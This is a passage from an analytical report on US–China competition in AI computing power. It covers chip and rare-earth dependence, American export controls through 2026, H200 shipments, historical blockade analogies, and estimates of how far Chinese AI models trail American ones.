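Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the final product itself. Analysts then remove or reduce some of the chips and trace the loss through the industries that use them.

In *Hidden Exposure*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used the same kind of data to show that indirect links make American dependence on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much greater than it appears in ordinary trade figures. That dependence is still modest for the economy as a whole.

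China scores higher than the United States on exposure in chips because it assembles much of the world's electronics and imported about $385 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil. Two other estimates are also higher for China, though they measure lost output rather than exposure.

| Estimate | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (report for SIA, 2022) | −16% of output | −11% of output | 1.5 |
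| US–China war over Taiwan (Bloomberg Economics, 2026) | −11% of GDP | −6.6% of GDP | 1.7 |
| Exposure to chip supply shocks (Epoch AI, 2026) | – | – | 2.7 |

The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its size is less certain because input–output models generally assume that industries use inputs in fixed proportions. Real firms would redesign products, run down stocks or save scarce chips for their most profitable goods. Input–output tables are also slow to appear and often group chips with other electronics. Bloomberg Economics' 2024 estimate, for example, used OECD data from 2018, before the AI boom.

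The ratio also describes whole economies, and for AI hardware alone the United States probably depends more on Taiwan than China does. Nearly all new American AI chips come through Taiwan, whereas Huawei now gets most of its dies from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A Taiwan shock could therefore damage Chinese industry as a whole more than American industry, but stop a larger share of America's new compute than of China's.

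### Rare earths and China's own controls

Input–output tables weigh products by price, so they are a poor guide to cheap materials that industry cannot do without. According to the US Geological Survey, the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, almost nothing in a $30 trillion economy. Yet chipmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds, which resist the corrosive plasma, and their machines use rare-earth magnets in precision motors. According to Ruberry, China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Its hold is strongest in refining, while ore is easier to find elsewhere.

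China began to use this position more forcefully in 2025. In April it required export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, and for magnets made with some of them. Magnet shortages soon interrupted car production abroad. In October China announced much broader rules, which covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths and called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, but the April licence requirements stayed in force.

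The episode had an effect in Washington, where, JPMorganChase observes, officials have been reluctant to retaliate while the United States depends on critical Chinese inputs. The bank adds that this has exposed the limits of denying China technology. China's 2.7-fold exposure does not give the United States 2.7 times the leverage, because a supplier that can halt a production line by withholding a few tonnes of yttrium has a strong position however small its share of the total cost.

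Rare earths are easier to replace than EUV machines. They are cheap enough to stockpile, and mines and refineries outside China already exist on a small scale. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends mineral reserves, more varied sources, second suppliers approved in advance and some investment in new capacity, and concludes that self-sufficiency is unrealistic. Advance approval matters because a fab may need months to test a new supplier's material, which is too long to wait during a shortage. The US-China commission warns that such dependence can take years to undo, but ASML took 18 years to bring EUV to market.

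## Export controls as denial of industrial mass

A country can outmatch a rival's industrial mass by building more or by keeping the rival from building, and the Allies did both in the Second World War. The United States relies on export controls to hold back Chinese AI. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which often refuses it, to send listed goods or technology to listed countries or users. Under the bureau's foreign direct product rules, goods made abroad with American technology or tools can also need a licence, so the controls bind foreign companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea.

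### What the controls cover

Controls on finished chips act fastest, because each accelerator kept out of China immediately leaves the country with less compute than it would have had. Regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

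Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect. They keep SMIC from making dense dies cheaply, but they don't affect the chips China already has. The most important control is the Netherlands' refusal since 2019, under American pressure, to license EUV machines for China. In 2023, the Netherlands also joined Japan in restricting other tools.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many finished chips Huawei can make, however many processor dies it has. The newest control covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, on chips that never enter China.

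| Controlled item | What China loses | What it has used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Compute it could install at once | Weaker Nvidia models, Huawei's chips, smuggling, renting |
| Chipmaking tools | Denser dies and higher yields | Multipatterning on older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Finished chips, even with dies to spare | Stockpiles, slower memory, CXMT's first HBM |
| Rented computing | Use of the newest chips abroad | Too early to tell |

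### From October 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and restricted the tools for making such chips. The original rule covered only chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. Under new rules issued on 17 October 2023, slowing the connections no longer exempted a chip, and Nvidia turned to the H20. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

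The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking, covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time and added two foreign direct product rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The rules took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until the end of the month to comply for some items, and Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up on Samsung's memory.

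Policy then changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. On 8 December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire rates at more than six times the H20's processing power.

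The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. Previously the bureau reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it now decides case by case. The exporter has to certify several things:

- exports to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States;
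- making the chips will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users;
- an independent laboratory has tested the chips in the United States.

The looser policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American territory, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China.

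### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that route. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication on 19 November, before the public had commented, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

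The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes restrictions on data centres located in embargoed countries, which would miss the rented clusters in South-East Asia. The licence requirement attaches to the chips, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes remote access itself as an export under the rule. The Wiley lawyers conclude that the bureau narrowed its old position without wholly abandoning it.

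The rule's 90-day period, which ends on 17 February 2027, is for data centres that already serve Chinese companies and want to continue. Johnson instead writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences. Shipments already in transit have until 21 December 2026. A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is vaguer than an order to disconnect its customers.

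A "significant volume" means more than 12 million TPP, in one data centre or in several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, or the processing power of roughly four of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million processor-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take 760 H100s about five months. A run of the size Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3 would take them more than two years. The threshold therefore allows small models and ordinary business use but rules out training at the frontier without a licence.

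Three other provisions affect how much compute the rule will really deny:

- The bureau will review licence applications case by case, so it can still approve large rentals.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social-media users, need no licence. ByteDance, the largest known Chinese renter, runs some of the biggest recommender systems in the world, and the same chips can often do other work.
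- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, but they still need a licence if they rent large volumes to Chinese customers.

The first effects seem substantial. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas. That split would be awkward for them, because Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's most in training. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

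### How many H200s reached China

American permission to sell the H200 has so far made little difference, because Beijing held most of the chips back. Nvidia's first deliveries to China, in the summer of 2026, made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the next quarter.

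Sales in that quarter, which ended on 25 October, were $2.4 billion. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without explaining why, that the company was no longer shipping the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would have sold 80,000 in the October quarter and at most 30,000 in the previous quarter. That total is consistent with press reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

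| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for exports in 2026 | 3 million |
| American approvals (10 companies, up to 100,000 each) | up to 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Sold to China by 25 October, at $30,000 each | 80,000–110,000 |

The Hong Kong stock would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so most of it cannot be in Nvidia's reported sales to China. Who owns the chips is unclear. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the hold-up to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

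In December 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing to import H20s as a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. China then got access to a better chip, the H200, but still let in only small batches. A deliberate policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for the H200.

### What three million would have added

McGuire estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Later figures support this estimate. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the exports would be nearly three times the 1.1 million H100e that all Chinese chipmakers are expected to produce in 2026, and about three times what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese memory alone.

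Another of his warnings has held up less well. He warned that the chips, split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, would give each company 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating. Colossus 2 had more than 750,000 H100e by the middle of 2026.

The January rule would not permit exports on this scale anyway. Since shipments to China may not exceed half of shipments to American users, Nvidia would need to have shipped 6 million H200s in the United States. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, most of them newer models.

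The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects instead that sales to China divert supply from American buyers. The size of the loss depends on what else Nvidia could make from the same parts. An H200 contains one large logic die and 141 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's B300 contains two dies of similar size, made on a closely related process, and 288 gigabytes of HBM. The dies and memory in 3 million H200s would be enough for almost 1.5 million B300s, rated at about 3.7 million H100e. American buyers would lose about 1.2 H100e for every one that China gained.

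That calculation assumes every die and memory stack has another buyer. This is reasonable while HBM is short worldwide, but it would not apply to H200s that Nvidia had already built and could not sell elsewhere. The rule forbids diversion, but outsiders cannot easily check the exporter's certificate because nobody can observe which chips TSMC would have made instead.

### What China would have had without controls

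Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept a quarter of the market, they would have bought about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

A lower estimate comes from spending. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, according to McGuire. If chips were divided in the same proportion, China would get an eighth of them, or 2.5 million H100e. This is probably too low, since Chinese companies spend so little partly because they cannot buy the chips.

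| Million H100e | Stock in China, end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated actual figure | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Without controls, at one eighth | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Without controls, at one quarter | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The 1.2 million figure combines Chinese production with about 100,000 H200s. The lines for 2026 without controls are shares of Nvidia's 23 million H100e and exclude Chinese-made chips. Nvidia also sold weaker chips in China in 2026. If the 678,000 that IDC counted in the first half of the year were as slow as the H20, they would add only about 100,000 H100e.

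By these estimates, controls had reduced the stock in China by between 28 and 64 per cent by the end of 2025, and cut additions in 2026 by between 59 and 79 per cent. The early rules were weaker in practice because Nvidia kept designing chips to fit them and Chinese buyers stockpiled before each deadline. Beijing itself caused part of the loss in 2026 by keeping out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would have raised the year's additions by half.

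Smuggling and renting reduce the effect further. Including the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented abroad, their total was 2.8 million, slightly more than the lower estimate of what they would have had in a free market. If that estimate is right, the controls changed where Chinese developers got their compute and what they paid for it, but did not reduce the amount. That is improbable, but it explains why the November rule targeted rented chips. SemiAnalysis' figure for smuggling is also higher than those used for the table. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which would be 1.1 to 1.8 million H100e at 0.85 to 1.4 kW each.

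The largest effect of export controls may be the chips they kept Huawei from making. TSMC manufactured Huawei's processors until 2020, including the first Ascend 910 on its 7 nm line. Had that continued, Huawei could have moved to the same processes as Nvidia and bought the same Korean memory. Nobody can say how good its chips would now be, but Huawei would not depend on SMIC's yields.

### What denial costs China in money

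The effect of export controls on cost is easier to see than their effect on quantity. At ChinaTalk's prices, Huawei's CloudMatrix costs about $26,700 per PFLOPS and Nvidia's rack about $14,400. The Huawei buyer pays 85 per cent more for the same rated speed, not counting the extra electricity.

Prices for Nvidia chips inside China have also risen. A university procurement result of 21 October 2026 listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $61,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). By the end of that month, a quote for an eight-chip server was roughly triple the price a year earlier. Buyers may not have paid the quoted price, and the worldwide memory shortage has raised prices everywhere. Still, buyers would be unlikely to face such a price if the Hong Kong chips were on the market.

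Buying 3 million H100e from Huawei instead of Nvidia would cost about $37 billion more, or some 0.2 per cent of China's yearly GDP. A government that regards AI as strategic would readily pay that, but it cannot because Huawei does not have 3 million H100e to sell.

### Blockade, purchase and embargo

Wartime governments learned that stopping an enemy's shipping was easier than stopping its economy. Britain blockaded Germany from September 1939, but until June 1941 Germany received Soviet grain, oil and manganese by rail. It also took French iron ore and the stocks of occupied countries, kept buying ore from Sweden, bought oil from Romania, and made fuel from coal. The blockade forced Germany to work to secure these supplies, but German munitions output kept rising until the last year of the war.

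The Allies also bought goods to keep them from Germany, a practice called preclusive purchasing. Their main target was wolfram, the ore of tungsten, which hardens cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. After the land route from Asia closed, Germany could get wolfram only from Spain and Portugal. British and American agents bid against German ones, which raised the Portuguese price more than tenfold. Miners responded by digging up more ore, and some of it reached Germany. Exports to Germany fell sharply only in 1944, when the Allies cut off Spain's oil and put heavy diplomatic pressure on Portugal. By then the German army had restricted its use of tungsten in ammunition and accepted less effective shells.

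Something like preclusive purchasing now happens for commercial reasons. Nvidia takes about half of the world's HBM, and American companies order most of what TSMC can package. Even without a ban, a Chinese chip designer that wanted to expand quickly would have to outbid them.

The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 was much more effective, but it brought on the war it was supposed to prevent. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. When Washington froze Japanese assets in July and stopped oil shipments, Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, less if it fought. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while they still had fuel, and to attack the American fleet that might stop them. Japan captured the fields and shipped oil home until American submarines sank its tankers.

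A country that expects to grow weaker with each month of an embargo has a reason to act early. China has more reason to wait, because its chip production is rising. Capturing Taiwan's fabs would also be far less useful than capturing an oilfield, because fabs need parts, chemicals and engineers from ASML and other foreign suppliers, who would stop sending them. China is more likely to retaliate with export controls of its own, as it has already tried with rare earths.

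### Olson's argument about substitutes

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that hardly any single good is indispensable to an economy. He studied Britain in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, when it depended heavily on imported food and its enemies tried to cut off the supply. The British ploughed up pasture, milled more of each grain into flour, fed less grain to livestock and ate more potatoes. By Olson's reasoning, a country denied a good loses the difference between what that good would have done and what the next best arrangement does. The country can also confine the shortage to the good's least important uses.

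German ball bearings are a famous example that supports his argument. Nearly every weapon with moving parts needed them, and about half came from the town of Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked it in August and October 1943 and lost 60 aircraft each time. Germany drew on stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings, and dispersed the factories. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production.

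Attacks on fuel had a different result. Production of aviation fuel at the German synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September after repeated bombing, according to the same survey. The plants were already Germany's substitute for imported oil, and it had no time to build another. By late 1944 it did not have enough fuel to fly its fighters and train pilots.

Controls on EUV and HBM fit O'Brien's argument that most Axis equipment was lost before it reached a battlefield, because they stop China from making the chips. But bombing also wasted the steel and labour Germany had already put into weapons, whereas export controls leave China's money and engineers free for other work, including the search for substitutes.

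### Are EUV and HBM exceptions?

China uses multipatterning as a substitute for EUV. As Olson would predict, the substitute works, but less well. SMIC gets lower transistor density and yields, but phones with chips made this way sell in large numbers.

EUV is unusual because of how long it takes to replace fully. When the First World War blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives and fertiliser, Germany made nitrogen compounds from air instead, using a process that the German firm BASF had run commercially since 1913. China, by contrast, has only a prototype of its own EUV machine and may not reach volume production until the 2030s.

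HBM has come closer to being an exception, at least in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make 5 million Ascend 910Cs if memory were plentiful. If so, the HBM shortage removes about as much compute as McGuire's 3 million H200s would add. The estimate is probably an upper limit, because 5 million chips would need some 58,000 wafers a month at the 18 per cent yield calculated earlier and about 80 dies of that size per wafer. That is nearly all the advanced capacity forecast for SMIC in 2026, leaving almost none for phones.

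Even so, Huawei kept making AI chips. Its 950PR, which needs no HBM, is an example of the substitution Olson described. Losing either input would not end Chinese AI chip production.

Losing access to EUV and HBM is more serious than losing imported wheat, because Olson wrote about single shortages, while China lacks both technologies and now faces limits on imported and rented chips as well. Each control closes off a substitute for something another control restricts, much as bombing Germany's synthetic fuel plants removed its substitute for crude oil. SMIC can shift wafers from phones to AI chips, but the extra dies still need HBM. Until November, a Chinese company short of both could rent chips instead.

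The other difference is growth. Britain needed roughly the same amount of food each year, so a workable substitute solved the problem permanently. Compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a substitute that arrives late is worth much less. At that rate, a producer one year behind the leader makes 40 per cent as much, and a producer three years behind makes 6 per cent. Huawei's 25-fold gap corresponds to about three and a half years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a producer three years behind would make 30 per cent as much as the leader, and Olson's argument would regain most of its force.

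### The case against the controls

The main objection to export controls is that they create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called them a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 in four years. IDC put it at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, and Huawei's at 28. Chinese companies that might have ignored Huawei now have to buy its chips, report their faults and write software for them. Beijing has told chipmakers to buy half their new equipment from domestic suppliers, Huawei is ahead of its chip schedule, and DeepSeek writes tools for Huawei's Ascend chips.

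American firms also lose sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. For the quarter to October 2026, it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, of which China accounted for only 2.2 per cent. At the old share of 20 to 25 per cent, sales to China would have been $22 billion to $27 billion.

The lost sales have cost Nvidia little so far, however, because it sells nearly everything it can make. Its data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in a year with almost no sales to China. The lost sales would cost it more if supply caught up with demand. Cloud companies that built data centres for Chinese customers are already bearing a cost.

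The timing suggests that the controls are not the only cause of China's push for self-sufficiency. China set up its Big Fund for chips in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025 the following year, well before the controls of October 2022. The H200 is stronger evidence, because Beijing turned away most of the chips when Washington offered them, so permission to buy did not weaken its wish for independence. Defenders of sales can answer that Beijing had learned from four years of American restrictions not to rely on the next licence, and the reversals over the H20 in 2025 can only have reinforced that lesson.

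The objection applies much more to finished chips than to tools and memory. Keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market, and Huawei's profits can pay for research and factories, but it can do less with those advantages without EUV tools and HBM. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT because it cannot make enough, so 600,000 imported H200s would mostly add to Chinese compute rather than take sales from Huawei. McGuire treats Huawei's small output as proof that the controls work.

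That answer depends on Huawei remaining short of parts. If CXMT and SMIC expand until Huawei has surplus chips, imports from Nvidia would start to displace Huawei's chips, and banning those imports would help Huawei more than it does now. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest the HBM shortage will last well beyond 2028. Export controls on tools and memory can prolong the shortage, but they also give Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. This helps them most in etching and deposition, where their machines are already good enough to use, and least in EUV, where they still have no machines to sell.

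## Whether more computing power brings a lasting advantage

Developers use compute to train better models, run the experiments that lead to them, and run many copies of a finished model at once. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its best models are only about four to eight months ahead. Its lead is much larger in the number of AI agents it can run and in what its developers earn.

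### Why each gain costs more than the last

While it trains, a language model tries to predict the next token of a text, and its error measures how badly it does so. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a curve to their errors. If developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the fit implies roughly:

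error = E + k × C^(−0.154)

Here C is the training compute, k is a constant, and E is the error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. Ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 30 per cent, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. If the United States put its whole sevenfold compute advantage into one model, that model's removable error would be about a quarter lower than that of a Chinese model built the same way.

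A small fall in error can make a model much more useful, so tests of what models can do are a better guide than error alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many such tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, each year's 14-point gain will cost about 3.5 times as much as the previous year's.

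More compute accounts for only part of that progress. Models without the reasoning step improved by 6 points a year, so a new method more than doubled the pace.

### What a sevenfold gap means in months

If compute grows at the same rate in both countries, the smaller one reaches the larger one's present level after:

months behind = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the formula's results for the national shares of 72 and 10 per cent, two models from 2025 and two data centres.

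| Comparison | Ratio | Months behind at 5-fold growth | At 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the United States and China | 7.2 | 15 | 26 |
| Training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | 19 | 22 | 38 |

Training compute has recently grown fivefold, while chip sales have grown 2.5-fold. Training compute cannot outgrow chip sales indefinitely. Developers have sustained the faster growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives the example of two companies with a fifth of the world's compute. If their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 per cent of it within five years.

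Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If growth in training compute then slowed towards 2.5-fold a year, the same sevenfold gap would take 26 months to close instead of 15, although each month would bring less progress.

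### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the compute figures. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Most of the newer measurements cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest of these in 2026 have come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the lag of open-weight models is a fair guide to China's. Two government bodies have measured this lag, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

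| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Best Chinese models, overall | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
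| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The July figure for GLM-5.2 comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model about equal to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI had put DeepSeek's model further behind. The British estimate, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*, has fallen from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has the latest figure for cyber tasks.

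These figures point to a shorter lag than in 2023–25, but the gap in scores has hardly changed. At the end of 2025 the best American model in Epoch AI's data scored about 154 and the best Chinese one about 145. Epoch AI puts the average gap between closed and open-weight models since January 2026 at 8 points. If American developers gained those 8 points in four months, they were improving at 24 points a year, well above the longer trend. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He put Moonshot's newest model at least four months behind, and more probably six, and argued that the lag has shortened but developers now make more progress each month.

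Some reports make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. Small percentages are easy to get on tests that every good model nearly passes. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much depends on the test:

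| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School olympiad mathematics | 98.6 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (unpublished test) | 41.7 | 78.0 |

Even on the science questions, GLM-5.2 gets nearly twice as many wrong. The difference is largest on CAISI's private programming test, whose answers developers cannot have trained their models on.

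Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similarly mixed reception in July. Users' votes ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as the end of the American lead. Days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest American models at cyber tasks.

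All these lags are also measured between public releases, so American developers that hold back their strongest models are further ahead than the table shows.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

Better methods explain much of the difference between 15 months and the measured lag. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. If both countries learn the methods at the same time, a year's progress equals a 14-fold increase in compute (5 × 2.8). At that rate, a sevenfold gap takes about nine months to close.

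American developers publish less than they used to, but researchers change jobs, rivals study finished products, and Chinese developers publish a lot. Nine months is close to the measured figures, so the explanation seems broadly right. However, the rate of improvement is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues measured it on models up to 2023.

Efficiency varies widely among the individual models in Epoch AI's records. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because neither xAI nor OpenAI published them.

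| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated version) | March 2025 | 3.4 | 137 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek scored 11 points more with a sixth of the compute. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only 2 points more, which is within the margin of error. Differences this large also occur within the United States, where GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. A developer can waste most of an advantage in chips, as Germany wasted its advantage in steel and coal.

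Chinese developers have had more reason to be careful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us"; his problem was the ban on advanced chips (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). Chinese developers also pay less for talent. The average Chinese AI engineer earns about $57,000 a year, according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

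The compute totals in the table leave out another company's model, which may have been one of Kimi's inputs. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that produced those answers, so the imitator needs far less compute.

In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts regard distillation as only part of the explanation for China's progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*). Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher quoted by Ostrovsky, expects the gap would be larger without it. Nobody outside the companies can say how much larger. The Decoder suggests that distillation is one reason Kimi K3 does much worse on cyber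 tasks than on other tasks. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns to imitate only the kinds of answers its developer collected.

Distillation is a good way to follow leading developers but a poor way to overtake them, because the imitator needs a better model to copy and access to that model. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation both adding to the pressure.

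The last possible explanation is that China gives more of its compute to its leading developers. Epoch AI estimates how much the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
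| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used 6.1 million H100e, about two fifths of the American total. If six Chinese developers split all of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate evenly, each would have about 470,000. That is a little over a quarter of OpenAI's compute, which puts them only ten months behind at fivefold growth. But Chinese companies also need chips for advertising, video recommendations and cloud customers. If the six had two fifths of the total, as in the United States, each would have about 200,000 H100e and be 16 months behind OpenAI. Concentration can therefore explain part of the short lag only if China concentrates its compute much more than the United States does, and there is little evidence that it does.

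### Where seven times as much counts as seven times as much

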